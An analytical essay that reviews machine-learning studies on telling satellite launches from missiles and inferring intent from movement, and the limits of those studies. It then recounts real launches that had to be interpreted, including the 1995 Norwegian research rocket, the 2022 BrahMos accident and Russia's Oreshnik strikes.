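*Machine Learning for Launch Assessment*, a 2021 study by Dichter that the US Air Force Research Laboratory supported, used data from real flights. Three rocket companies' public webcasts showed each rocket's height and speed on screen, and Dichter recorded both once a second for the first ten minutes of 122 launches. Of these, 80 went to low orbit, 33 went to higher orbits or beyond, and nine were suborbital, meaning that the rocket came back down without entering orbit.

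Two launches of the same rocket rarely have exactly the same timing. One may burn its engines a little longer or throttle back a little earlier, so a second-by-second comparison would make similar flights look different. Dynamic time warping stretches or compresses one recording to fit the other. The program builds a grid with a row for each second of the unknown flight and a column for each second of a recorded one. Each cell holds the squared difference between the two flights' heights and speeds at those moments. The program then finds the route from the top row to the bottom with the smallest total, moving only forward in time. The average of the cells along that route is the distance between the two flights. The route may begin in any column, so a rocket that the sensors pick up late can match the middle of a recording.

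In one of Dichter's examples, the program had to identify a low-orbit launch by one of the smaller companies from data starting 140 seconds after lift-off. The first reading matched two companies' rockets equally well. After 30 seconds of data, the strongest matches were low-orbit launches by the right company.

To measure accuracy, Dichter removed one launch at a time, cut a random piece out of it and had the program identify the piece by comparing it with the remaining 121 launches. He repeated this 100,000 times. The best version used the three nearest matches and gave more weight to rare types, which partly corrects for an unbalanced library. The table shows the share of each launch type that this version labelled correctly.

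| Length of data | Suborbital | Low orbit | Higher orbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 98.1% | 91.6% | 59.5% |
| 10 seconds | 99.0% | 92.2% | 65.1% |
| 20 seconds | 100% | 94.0% | 69.3% |
| 30 seconds | 100% | 94.6% | 72.5% |

The pieces came from between 30 seconds and five minutes after lift-off, so many of the single readings came well into the flight. The 98% result for a single reading therefore doesn't mean that the program can recognise a suborbital rocket as it leaves the pad.

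The small number of suborbital flights is a bigger problem. Repeating the test 100,000 times gives precise percentages, but they still describe only nine flights. Even if a program correctly identified nine out of nine independent flights, its true failure rate could be as high as 28%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The nine flights may not have been independent. One company contributed eight launches, and the program's scores for recognising that company's rockets were 98.1%, 99.0%, 100% and 100%, the same as its scores for suborbital flights. Most or all of the suborbital flights were therefore probably that company's. If so, the program may have learned only to recognise one small rocket, and we can conclude little about missiles from that. None of the nine was a missile attack, and an intercontinental missile is harder to tell from a satellite launcher because it reaches nearly the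 same speed.

With 30 seconds of data, the program made the opposite mistake, labelling a satellite launch as suborbital, in only 0.3% of the low-orbit trials. On those figures, a "suborbital" label is about 330 times as probable for a suborbital flight as for a launch to low orbit. That likelihood ratio is strong, but it depends on the 0.3%. The library has only 80 low-orbit launches, so one or two unusual flights could account for all of those mistakes. If the rate held for all 300 or so orbital launches in a year, the program would wrongly label about one a year as suborbital.

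### Sorting missiles by range and type

Other researchers assume the rocket is a missile and try to work out which kind. The answer affects how long air defence crews have and which interceptor they should use. Singh, Padmanabhan and Agarwal (2014), in *Dynamic classification of ballistic missiles using neural networks and hidden Markov models*, sorted missiles by range from simulated radar data. They compared a neural network, which learns numerical weights from examples, with a hidden Markov model, which treats a flight as a series of stages that the sensors observe only indirectly. Both were right more than 95% of the time, and the neural network was faster.

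Their programs divided each flight into short overlapping windows so that the same network could handle both short and long flights. Singh (2015) gave the four inputs as height, speed, acceleration and specific energy in a doctoral thesis on the same work, *Real Time Classification of Ballistic Missiles for Defence Applications*. Specific energy is the energy per kilogram that a missile has from its motion and height. It is a natural guide to range because a missile with more of it when its engines stop can generally fly further. But a long-range missile passes through the energies of a short-range one on its way up, so early in the flight the program has to rely on how the inputs are changing.

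Singh also tested the programs with noisy data, with two seconds of data missing, and with missiles that strayed from their usual paths. The last test matters because a country can fire the same missile on a high, steep path or a low, flat one. According to Dichter, the 2014 study covered five missile types, each able to fly a normal, high or low trajectory.

In a master's thesis at Auburn University, *On the Classification of Intermediate Range Missiles During Launch*, Eckert (2020) simulated launches of several types of missile and added errors calculated from standard radar equations. A simple filter then smoothed the tracks by predicting each new position and correcting part of the error. A support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two types, identified every missile in the test set and did better than a neural network.

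That score applies to missiles from the simulator that also supplied the training examples. Most of this work, including recent studies, has the same limitation. *Trajectory Prediction Algorithm of Missile Based on Physics-Augmented Deep Learning* (2026), which predicts a missile's path during the boost phase, reports high precision in simulated tests. *A novel method for training and classification of ballistic and quasi-ballistic missiles* (2013) is an exception. Singh, Padmanabhan and Agarwal trained their network on simulated measurements and used a real radar track for the final check. One real track can expose a serious mismatch between the simulator and the world, but it can't supply an error rate.

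### Rockets that are not in the library

A classifier like this can only choose among the types it was given. If a new type of missile appears, a nearest-neighbour program will still find the 25 closest points and report their types, however distant those points are. The crew could not tell from the percentages alone that the missile was new, because 25 distant neighbours of the same type produce a score of 100%.

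Dichter saw a mild form of this in the real launches. Rockets on less common paths had no close match in the library, so the program relied on distant matches and was more likely to make mistakes. Dichter thought this sparseness was the main reason the program confused low and higher orbits, and proposed filling the gaps with simulated flights. Simulation works for a satellite launcher whose performance is public, but is harder for a foreign missile that nobody outside its own country has measured.

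López García's missiles mostly had final climb angles below about 50 degrees, because steeper paths take longer and give defences more time. The data lack launches like North Korea's tests of intercontinental missiles, which were fired almost vertically so that they would come down in the sea nearby. On López García's charts, such a missile might well appear among the anti-satellite weapons, which the program already confuses with missiles.

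A missile could also burn out unusually quickly. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) assumes a boost phase of three minutes for a long-range missile, but cites Defense Department studies that found designers could cut it to less than a minute. The satellites would then have much less time to take readings, and the missile might burn out before reaching the height at which López García's answers become reliable. Its very high acceleration would distinguish it from any satellite launcher, but only to a program or person able to interpret it.

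A simple safeguard is to report the distance to the nearest match along with the label. A crew could then tell a launch that closely matches a Soyuz from one that only resembles a Soyuz more than any other rocket on file. Choosing how large the distance must be to raise a warning would take real flights of unfamiliar rockets, and each rocket type can provide only one, because it is on file after that.

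In a September 2026 notice to contractors, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wrote that existing software struggles to "track emerging threats, and keep threat models current", according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The unit asked for alerts with confidence scores within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably within two. That speed helps crews facing many missiles at once, but calibrating the scores would require records of how often earlier scores were right.

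### Software for discarding false tracks

The defence company Northrop Grumman developed False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, the program that has come closest to use in an American warning centre. It does a simpler job than any of these, helping crews decide whether a track from the infrared satellites is a missile. It compares features such as speed, height and movement with those of past tracks, and unlike most of the research programs, it learned from real data.

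Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, gave the Space Force's figures. Personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, and there are about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These figures can't describe the same stage of the work, because together they would mean about five real missiles a month, and a quiet shift at Buckley handles between six and 20. Perhaps the 1,200 false alarms are raw tracks, most of which existing software removes before anybody looks at them.

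In a trial with more than 100,000 tracks, the program cut false tracks by 80% without discarding a real event. At the ratio Sodders gives, that would still leave 240 false tracks for each real one. If the trial had the same mix as everyday operations, it included only about 83 real events, and a program that loses 1% of real events would still have about a 43% chance of losing none of them. Losing none in a trial with thousands of real events would be much stronger evidence.

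How a system handles a doubtful track matters as much as its error rate. Sodders describes software that reduces the number of false events presented to operators. John Stengel, a Northrop director, told the defence technology news site C4ISRNET that the system would flag a track that did not look like a real missile but still present it to a person for the decision. An operator would therefore still see the track of an unfamiliar missile and might notice what the program had missed. Stengel also said that developers have to add countries' new and modified weapons to the training data.

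The Space Force expected to accept the program for operations by March 2025, and Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, also reported that operational use would start that year. It is unclear whether it did, since the Space Force does not appear to have announced that the program is in use. According to Space Operations Command, a squadron at Buckley accepted new data-processing software for missile warning in September 2025. Edwards (2026), in *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making*, reported that the service's AI tools include systems that help missile warning operators identify tracked threats. Either the new software or these tools might include Northrop's program.

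Automation does not always beat the crews, either. A March 2026 profile from the American military's news service, DVIDS's *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, credits an operator in a mobile warning unit with beating an automated task "100% of the time" on the speed and accuracy of missile reports. The profile doesn't say how many trials there were, so it is an anecdote, but it concerns equipment that crews were actually using.

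### The same missile for a test and an attack

These experiments make it likely that software can tell a satellite launch from a missile once it has good data from enough of the boost phase. The strongest evidence comes from López García, whose program never confused a space launcher with either weapon when given perfect data and accumulated readings. This also makes physical sense, because reaching orbit takes more speed than a missile needs.

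The same success does not help distinguish a missile test from a missile attack. The US Air Force tests the Minuteman III by launching missiles from its operational force, with unarmed payloads, from California. A Minuteman fired in war would climb in much the same way, and López García's program would correctly label both flights "ballistic missile". The likelihood ratio between a test and an attack would be about one, so the label would barely change the odds between them.

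López García and Dichter both left out the two measurements that would help most in telling a test from an attack, launch site and heading. There was a good reason for this, since a program that recognises a missile by its flight alone works wherever the missile comes from. But warning crews use both measurements and could add them back. A missile that leaves a known test site towards a known stretch of ocean is much more likely to be a test than one that leaves an operational base towards a foreign capital.

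The program would then need a record of where each country usually tests its missiles, so it would rely on knowledge of governments' habits as well as of rockets. It would fail when a government broke its habit, for instance by testing a missile from an operational base or launching an attack from a test site.

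## Experiments that claim to predict intent from movement

Other programs go beyond identifying the type of vehicle. They assign an intent, such as "attack" or "reconnaissance", to an aircraft, ship or gliding weapon based on its movements, often with about 90% accuracy. If the same method worked for missiles, it might distinguish a test from an attack where the rocket-type classifiers cannot. Whether it would work depends on what "attack" meant in the training data and who labelled it.

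An early paper on ships shows the difficulty of predicting intent from movement. In *Hostile Intent Enumeration using Soft Computing Techniques*, Biswas and Nene (2014) described a patented formula that estimates how likely a vessel is to attack. It uses the vessel's distance from whatever the defender is protecting, its distance from other places it might be heading for, and how far it has strayed from a direct route. Biswas and Nene objected that the formula fixes in advance how an attacker moves, and that hostility "has different meanings for different observers". They proposed training a neural network on past attacks instead.

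Biswas and Nene (2015), in *Hostile Intent Identification by Movement Pattern Analysis*, trained a neural network to identify hostile objects in a simulated stretch of sea. They gave it the map positions of five objects, each labelled hostile or not. The network labelled every object in the test data correctly. But they had only 494 recorded situations, which they expanded to 59,280 examples by listing the five objects in all 120 possible orders. They then seem to have drawn the training and test examples at random from the enlarged set. If so, practically every test example was a training situation with the objects renumbered, and the perfect score is little evidence that the network could identify hostile objects in new situations.

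### Four measurements and three rules

Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, give enough detail to follow an intent label from start to finish. They designed their program for a combat pilot who meets one unknown aircraft. For data, they simulated 500 flights of 20 seconds for each of eight types, including bombers, airliners, fighters, helicopters and air-to-air missiles. The program first identifies the type from height, speed, acceleration, turn rate and radar reflection. It then works out the intent using four measurements of how the two aircraft are placed:

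- Range is the distance between them.
- The aspect angle shows where the unknown aircraft is. It is 0° directly behind the pilot and 180° directly ahead.
- The attacker deviation angle lies between the unknown aircraft's course and the straight line to the pilot. At 0° it is flying straight at the pilot.
- The off angle lies between the two aircraft's courses. At 0° they are parallel.

Three rules taken from fighter doctrine use these measurements to classify the unknown aircraft. It is classed as attacking if the range is shrinking, it points towards the pilot and, when it is behind, its course is within 90° of the pilot's. "Points towards" means that the deviation angle is smaller than the aspect angle, or smaller than 180° minus the aspect angle when the aircraft is ahead. With an aspect angle of 30°, its course must be less than 30° off the line to the pilot. The limit shrinks as the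 aircraft gets closer to being directly behind the pilot. As written, an aircraft exactly behind the pilot and flying straight at the pilot would fail the test, because both angles would be zero.

The intent label combines this verdict with the type of aircraft.

| Type of aircraft | Attacking | Not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Bomber, fighter, air-to-air missile | Hostile | Suspicious |
| Military helicopter, small drone | Hostile | Non-hostile |
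| Airliner, other civilian aircraft | Suspicious | Non-hostile |

The published definitions overlap, since an attacking military helicopter also fits the definition of "suspicious". The table lists it as hostile, as in the paper's own example.

A decision tree, which learns a series of yes-or-no questions from examples, then predicts the label. Its six inputs are how strongly the program believes the aircraft belongs to each of the three groups and the share of each second during which each rule held. The label was computed from almost the same quantities. The simulator had also generated its attacking flights by steering them to approach and point at the pilot. The tree's 93% accuracy therefore mostly measures how well it can recover a formula from slightly inexact values of that formula's own terms. Some of its errors probably occur because the program misidentified the aircraft's type,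 which it got right 88% of the time.

In one of the demonstrations, an air-to-air missile flies towards the pilot and the program labels it hostile. When the missile veers away, the label changes to "suspicious". The label describes where the missile is pointing, so it can change even if whoever fired the missile has not changed any plan.

### Combining evidence from one second to the next

The program makes a new prediction every second and has to merge it with the earlier ones. Bhutia and colleagues do this with Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence. Ordinary probability divides all belief among individual explanations. Dempster-Shafer theory also lets a program assign part of its belief to a group of explanations without dividing it among them. For example, a program can put 0.6 on "hostile" and leave 0.4 on "any of the three", favouring none of them.

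To combine two readings, the program multiplies each part of one by each part of the other and assigns each product to what the two parts have in common. Suppose the first reading is 0.6 hostile and 0.4 uncommitted, and the second is 0.7 hostile and 0.3 uncommitted. Only the product of the two uncommitted parts, 0.4 times 0.3, remains uncommitted, so the result is 0.88 hostile and 0.12 uncommitted. If the second reading were instead 0.7 non-hostile and 0.3 uncommitted, the product of the hostile and non-hostile parts, 0.42, would be contradictory. Dempster's rule discards that product and scales up the rest to sum to 1, which gives 0.31 hostile, 0.48 non-hostile and 0.21 uncommitted.

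Bhutia and colleagues set the uncommitted part equal to the classifier's error rate, so a tree that is right 93% of the time leaves 0.07 uncommitted. This makes the total hard to reverse. If the tree gives the same answer with full confidence for five seconds, the uncommitted part shrinks to 0.07⁵, or about two in a million. If the aircraft then turns away, it would take five seconds of equally confident contrary readings just to bring the two labels level. In their tests, the plain rule scored 85%, while the tree without any combining scored 93%.

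To fix this, they measure how far each new reading lies from the accumulated belief. If the gap exceeds a threshold, which they tuned for accuracy, the program discards the accumulated belief and starts again from the new reading. This version scored 93%, the same as the tree alone. They report a gain in the program's confidence when it is right, but don't check whether the extra confidence is justified. They also acknowledge that the method does not model deception.

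### Attack or feint

Deep-learning studies of air combat use more categories. *A GRU-Based Method for Predicting Intention of Aerial Targets* (Teng, Song and colleagues, 2021) used 10,000 samples from a combat simulator, each labelled with one of seven intents: attack, feint, penetration, surveillance, reconnaissance, jamming or retreat. Each sample had 12 consecutive snapshots of 16 features, such as speed, distance, heading and whether the enemy's radar was on. A gated recurrent unit, a neural network that carries a memory from one snapshot to the next, processed the snapshots both forwards and backwards in time. A computer assigned the labels "according to the rules", and experts corrected the ambiguous ones.

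The network was right 90.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 89.7% when it had to predict the last snapshot half a second ahead, but only about 70% a full second ahead. Some of its errors came from confusing feints with attacks, which Teng and colleagues attributed to similar features and deception. In the half-second test it recognised 90.6% of attacks, and 82.3% of its "attack" answers were right. If the test data had the same mix as the whole set, in which 18% of samples were attacks, the network was about 20 times as likely to answer "attack" for an attack as for anything else. That is a useful likelihood ratio, but if a pilot had put the chance of an attack at one in 1,000, an "attack" answer would raise it only to about 2%.

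Xia, Chen and Fang (2023), in *Air Combat Intention Recognition with Incomplete Information*, tried to detect feints directly. They built a decision tree from 24 simulated records, and it classified a simulated enemy fighter as attacking. A second formula then scored the fighter's tendency to attack, with 0.5 as the threshold. Two of its inputs, the enemy's motivation and the pilot's preference for aggression, were unknown, so the researchers set both to 0.5. An expert supplied a figure for the battlefield situation. The score was 0.41, which changed the classification from "attack" to "feint". They write that an enemy's intention "cannot be directly observed", and their own assumptions about the enemy's aims helped determine the result. One simulated case cannot show whether the change was correct.

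A fairer test would use attacks that the model was not trained on. *AeroIntent* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 990 drone flights with 22 flight programs, each written to carry out one of five missions: transit, reconnaissance, probe, strike or escape. It tested models on flight programs kept out of training. The best model that used only the drone's track, adapted from the air-combat model in *Attention-TCN-BiGRU* (2021), identified the mission correctly 67.9% of the time. The paper's own model, which also used a camera image, reached 71.6%. Guessing would score 20%.

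Results varied widely between missions, which the averages don't show. The two models recognised 89% and 94% of the strikes, but only 3% and 24% of the probes, in which a drone approaches without committing to an attack. Part of the reason is that Chen and colleagues had only three probe programs, so they trained each model on one and tested it on another. The shortage is worse in the nuclear case, where nobody has even one example of an opening attack. Their model also did worse early in a flight. On a score that weights all five missions equally, it fell from 70% with the full track to 44% with the first quarter.

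### Where a gliding weapon will come down

Predicting the target of a hypersonic glide vehicle is a more relevant problem. A rocket carries the vehicle up and releases it to glide and turn at more than five times the speed of sound. The defender knows that the vehicle is a weapon but not where it will land. *Attack Intent Inference of Hypersonic Glide Vehicle* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses "attack intent" to mean which of six possible targets the vehicle will hit.

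The program estimates the vehicle's position and motion from radar and simulates 2,000 ways the flight could continue, with different bank angles. It sorts the simulated flights by the target they reach and discards those that reach none. For each target, it uses the matching flights to predict where the vehicle should be at the next radar reading. Each target starts with a one-in-six probability, and the program uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of targets whose predictions fit the reading.

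It also uses a "threat value" that the defender gives each target, on the assumption that an attacker prefers valuable ones. If the vehicle is exactly where it would be on the way to either of two targets, the formula favours the more valuable one, and does so again at the next reading. Another parameter for each target makes the predictions less certain when the vehicle does not behave as expected.

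Nam and colleagues ran each test case 300 times, with a simulated vehicle that was already gliding when the radar found it. When the vehicle flew to the most valuable target, the program identified that target quickly. When the target was picked at random, the probabilities took longer to converge. In both cases the program was faster and more accurate than two older methods, one of which took about 230 seconds to give the right target a 90% probability. The true target was always on the list of six, which a real defender could not count on.

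Knowing the likely target also helps predict the path. Nam and colleagues note that predictions from physics alone can be off by hundreds of kilometres when a glide vehicle turns suddenly. *A Trajectory Prediction Method for Reentry Glide Vehicles via Adaptive Cost Function* (He, Li and colleagues) infers the attack intention first, uses it to predict the rest of the flight, and reports smaller accumulated errors in simulation than existing methods. This helps in aiming an interceptor, and it does not require knowing why the attacker chose the target.

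### From air combat to nuclear launches

These studies use "intent" to mean a manoeuvre, a mission written into a simulator or a destination, and none tests whether a program can infer what a government wants to achieve. If Bhutia and colleagues' rules were adapted to a missile heading for the defender's capital, they would label it hostile whether it was a stray test, a demonstration shot above the city, a limited strike or the first of several hundred missiles. The label would have a likelihood ratio of one between any two of these, so it would not help distinguish them.

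A ballistic missile's movement also provides much less evidence of intent than an aircraft's. A pilot makes new choices every few seconds, and each turn or change of speed is evidence of what the pilot is doing. An ordinary ballistic warhead only coasts after burnout, so tracking it for another ten minutes makes the predicted aim point more precise but reveals no new decision. A last stage that releases several warheads does manoeuvre, and its movements may show how many targets there are and where they are.

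The method of ranking destinations does carry over to missiles. During the boost phase, software could simulate many possible burnout times, group the simulated paths by the city or base they would reach, and update the ranking with each satellite reading. Officials would then have a ranked list of places at risk before the aim point was known precisely. The list would need a "none of these" entry. Without one, the program would respond to a demonstration shot towards empty sea by ranking cities until the missile's path ruled them all out.

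Dempster-Shafer theory could also be useful, because it lets a program assign belief to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. A program might put 0.9 on the group "demonstration shot, limited strike or opening attack" and nothing on any one of the three, which accurately describes what a single track shows. But to get probabilities, Bhutia and colleagues use a standard formula that divides a group's share equally among its members, so each of the three would get 30%. That equal division is a prior, and it differs from both the hopeful adviser's and the fearful one's.

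## Real launches that had to be interpreted

Every flight in those experiments was labeled with the correct answer. When a real rocket takes off, the warning crew, its commanders and sometimes a president have to work out what the launch means from the track and whatever else they know. Since the 1990s, governments have had to do this several times in public view, taking anywhere from minutes to weeks.

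### The research rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII, a four-stage research rocket, from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian radars detected it, and Russian computers misidentified it as a Trident, an American nuclear missile launched from submarines.

According to *False alarm, nuclear danger*, the radars could not see the start of the flight because the first two stages fell away below the radar horizon. The third also burned out below it, but its momentum carried it into view behind the fourth, which was still burning. The distance and relative speed between the two stages were close to those between a Trident and its discarded first stage. The fourth stage flew at about the height and speed of a Trident during its second-stage burn. The rocket then dropped its nose cone at roughly the point where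 a Trident drops its own.

Wright (2015), in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*, adds that the radars' resolution was too low to measure the stages' size, so the computer could compare only their positions and speeds with its stored examples. A nearest-neighbour program would make the same mistake if its library contained Tridents but no large research rockets. Scientists had launched more than 600 rockets from Andøya by then, but none nearly as big as this one.

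Although the rocket was alone and flying north, away from Russia, Russian officers had reason to see it as the possible start of an attack. Its path crossed the route that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere knocks electrons loose from the air below, and the disturbed region absorbs and bends radar beams for some minutes. A Trident with several warheads could have set off a pattern of such explosions and blinded the Russian radars just before the main attack came over the horizon.

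The best evidence that the rocket was not meant to hide an attack came from Russia's satellites. They viewed the missile fields in the United States at a grazing angle, so a climbing missile would appear against the black of space. *False alarm, nuclear danger* argues that Russian leaders therefore almost certainly knew that no land-based missiles were in flight. But the satellites did not reliably cover the oceans, so they could not rule out a volley of Trident missiles from submarines. The article suggests this may be why the Russians tracked the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near its highest point, before ending the alert.

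Detecting no other launches is stronger evidence that there were none where sensor coverage is better. Suppose satellites would detect a mass launch from the American missile fields 95% of the time (an invented figure). Seeing nothing there is then 20 times more likely if there was no launch, so the odds of a land-based attack fall by a factor of 20. Seeing nothing in an unwatched part of the Atlantic has a likelihood ratio of one, so it doesn't change the odds of an attack from there. A program that counted missiles without recording which areas the sensors covered would treat the two cases the same.

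Norway had announced the launch on 21 December 1994, when its foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo that scientists would launch a four-stage Black Brant XII and two small weather rockets. The letter gave the launch site and the areas where each stage would fall. The scientists had to wait for the right conditions, so the letter listed every morning from 15 January to 10 February as a possible launch time. Chatham House, a London research institute, notes that the 1988 agreement under which Washington and Moscow told each other about missile launches did not apply to a scientific rocket.

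The letter did not reach the radar crews, and nobody outside Russia knows why. Chatham House reports a claim that the Russian foreign ministry failed to pass it to the military, while an American senator said it was lost in the mail. Someone may also have filed it as a routine notice and missed the words "four stage". Norway had given five weeks' notice, so more time would not have helped.

### How close it came to war

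Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) presents Western and Russian accounts of what happened next in Moscow, which differ widely. Peter Vincent Pry, who had worked for the CIA, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". President Boris Yeltsin said publicly that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time to talk to the defence minister and generals while they tracked the rocket.

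Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, gave a calmer account, in which the system automatically passed the alert up as far as the briefcase, officials assessed it within minutes, and missile crews reportedly never heard of it. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces who co-wrote *False alarm, nuclear danger*, thought it highly unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin. He rated the danger at 3 out of 10. He said the Russian system is not designed to launch in response to a single missile, and that the standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory.

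Podvig also found it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day. They would have had motives. The newspaper *Kommersant* suggested at the time that Moscow, whose army was doing badly in Chechnya, wanted to remind the West of its nuclear weapons. In 1997 *Izvestia* reported that the officers who ran the warning system were resisting a plan to put them under the missile forces, and that the episode showed Yeltsin how important they were.

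The sceptics have the better case. The main evidence that the alert reached the top is Yeltsin's own statement, and he had reasons to exaggerate. Even the length of the alert is uncertain. Wright puts it at about ten minutes, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) has the leaders watching until the last stage fell into the sea. The Center also repeats a report that one commander mistook the falling stages for extra warheads. If that is true, a person as well as a computer misread the radar track, and the person's mistake made the launch look more threatening.

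The dispute also affects the probability models. Barrett and colleagues based their estimate of a one-in-three chance of a launch in calm times on the 1995 incident alone. If Podvig is right that the warning never reached Russia's leaders, the incident doesn't count, and the same formula gives one in two. Treating the incident as less serious therefore raises the estimated danger, because it removes the model's only example of a leader's restraint.

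Both sides agree that the computers classified the rocket as a Trident and that people with more information corrected the error before anyone acted. Russia and the United States were on good terms in 1995, having agreed the year before to stop aiming missiles at each other. Wright thinks the same track could have been much more dangerous during a crisis. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, since a crisis raises the prior probability of an attack without changing the track.

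### The same kind of rocket in 1999

Norway launched another large research rocket in January 1999, and this time there was no alert. The chief spokesman for Russia's missile forces announced that the warning system had detected the rocket and confirmed that its path posed no threat, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a "Routine" Event This Time*. Norway had notified Russia before both launches, but in 1999 the notice seems to have reached the right people.

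The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, credited better communication between the foreign and defence ministries, and thought the warning computers might also have become better at telling rockets apart. The first explanation is enough, because a crew told to expect a research rocket from Andøya will read a Trident-like track from there as a research rocket, however the computer classifies it.

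Relations were worse in January 1999 than in 1995, so a better political climate does not explain the difference. Russia had recalled its ambassador from Washington a month earlier over the American and British bombing of Iraq. Two launches are far from a controlled experiment, and the Russian officers had also learned from the embarrassment of 1995. Still, the comparison suggests that a launch notice that reaches the right people can outweigh both an alarming track and diplomatic tension.

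### North Korea's failed satellite

On 31 August 1998, North Korea fired a rocket eastwards over Japan without warning anyone. American and Japanese officials at first described it as a test of a two-stage ballistic missile. Four days later, North Korea announced that the rocket had put a satellite into orbit and that the satellite was broadcasting patriotic songs. American trackers found no new object in orbit. On 14 September, the State Department said that North Korea had tried and failed to launch a very small satellite.

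It took two weeks partly because American analysts had not expected a third stage, and the flight looked different once they knew it had one. The rocket also broke down before it could reach orbit. A program trained on successful satellite launches would have had no good match for it, and could not have identified it from the failure to reach orbit, because neither a missile test nor a failed satellite launch gets there.

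Japan's Defence Agency reviewed the evidence and disagreed with the Americans, deciding in the autumn that a missile test was the more likely explanation. The two governments were close allies and had weeks to study the same flight. In a sense both could be right, because a rocket that can lift a satellite over Japan also shows that its owner is learning to build long-range missiles. Launch data could help determine whether there was a third stage and what path it followed, but not whether North Korea's leaders cared more about the satellite or the missile technology.

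Nobody treated the rocket as an attack, so the delay did little harm. But if a government had needed an answer within ten minutes, it would have had to act on the first answer, which the United States later withdrew.

### A missile that nobody meant to fire

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. Both countries have nuclear weapons. The missile, which flies at nearly three times the speed of sound, took off from northern India and came down near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. By Pakistan's account, it was in the air for less than seven minutes and spent more than half of that time over Pakistan.

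Pakistan's military said that the missile first headed towards an Indian firing range, then turned sharply towards the border. A cruise missile can do this because it is powered and steered throughout its flight, whereas a ballistic missile's destination is fixed at burnout. Programs that infer intent from movement, such as the one Bhutia and colleagues built for fighter pilots, would treat a turn towards the defender as a sign of attack, but this turn did not result from a decision to attack Pakistan.

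Pakistan could see at once that the missile had landed without exploding, but India did not explain the launch for two days. On 11 March, India said that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused the accidental firing, and called the incident deeply regrettable. Pakistan asked why India had not told it immediately. In August, India dismissed three air force officers after an inquiry found that they had departed from standard procedures.

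The flight was so short that the missile landed before Pakistan's leaders could have made a considered decision. They chose not to retaliate afterwards, when they knew there had been one missile, no explosion and no second launch. That decision did not come from identifying intent in the missile's track.

Three years later, in May 2025, India deliberately fired the same type of missile, the BrahMos, at Pakistani air bases during four days of fighting. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said in a television interview that July that the military had had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile heading for the Nur Khan base, near the capital, carried a nuclear warhead. He may have exaggerated how short the time was, but no radar could have identified the warhead even with much longer. Anyone deciding in that time would have had to rely on what they already believed,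 chiefly that India arms the BrahMos with conventional warheads and had so far kept the fighting conventional.

### Oreshnik

On 21 November 2024, Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Oreshnik is dual-capable, meaning it can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. It is an intermediate-range missile (3,000 to 5,500 kilometres), and it released several warheads that fell on the city at very high speed.

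Ukraine's air force initially called the weapon an intercontinental missile. American officials corrected this within hours, saying it was an experimental intermediate-range missile based on an older Russian design. Ukrainian intelligence traced the launch to Kapustin Yar, a test range. A program that relied on each country's testing habits would have counted the site as evidence of a test, and would have been at least partly wrong.

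Washington had other information. The American embassy in Kyiv had closed the day before because of a possible large air attack. The Kremlin's spokesman said Russia had sent an automatic warning 30 minutes before the launch through its nuclear risk reduction centre, which exchanges such messages with a counterpart in Washington. The Pentagon confirmed that the United States had received brief advance notice. William Alberque, the analyst who had noted the lack of nuclear preparations, told Reuters there would be "a huge signature" if Russia were preparing to use nuclear weapons.

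How much the missing signs prove depends on how likely American intelligence would be to notice preparations for a nuclear launch. If it would notice them nine times in ten, seeing none is ten times as likely before a conventional launch as before a nuclear one. If it would notice them half the time, seeing none is only twice as likely. One warhead is easier to move quietly than a hundred, so missing signs are the weakest evidence against the smallest nuclear attack. Alberque also spoke after the missile had landed, when everyone knew it was not nuclear.

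President Vladimir Putin described the launch as both retaliation for Ukrainian strikes with American and British missiles and a test of the new weapon under combat conditions, according to *Russia's New Oreshnik Ballistic Missile*, a page from the Russian state media outlet Sputnik. The launch was both a test and an attack, which tables of launches list as separate categories.

Russia fired an Oreshnik at Ukraine again in January 2026, at the western city of Lviv, about 60 kilometres from Poland. According to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, *Putin sends warning to Ukraine and West* (2026), a senior Ukrainian official said the missile hit a state enterprise and was probably carrying inert warheads, as in 2024. Inert warheads usually indicate a test, but Russia had now aimed them at a city in wartime. Podvig thought Russia was using the missile as a signal, so destruction was "not necessarily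 the goal", and guessed that it was a general signal of resolve to escalate.

Others read the message differently. Gerhard Mangott, an Austrian specialist on Russia, thought Moscow was angry at being left out of talks between the Americans, the Ukrainians and the Europeans. Mick Ryan, an Australian military expert, connected the strike with Russia's recent setbacks, above all the American capture of its ally Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. Russia's defence ministry said the strike was a response to a drone attack on one of Putin's homes, but Ukraine denied that attack had happened, and even some Russian war bloggers criticised the explanation. All these readings fit the same track, target and warheads, and more than a year of experience with the weapon had not narrowed them much.

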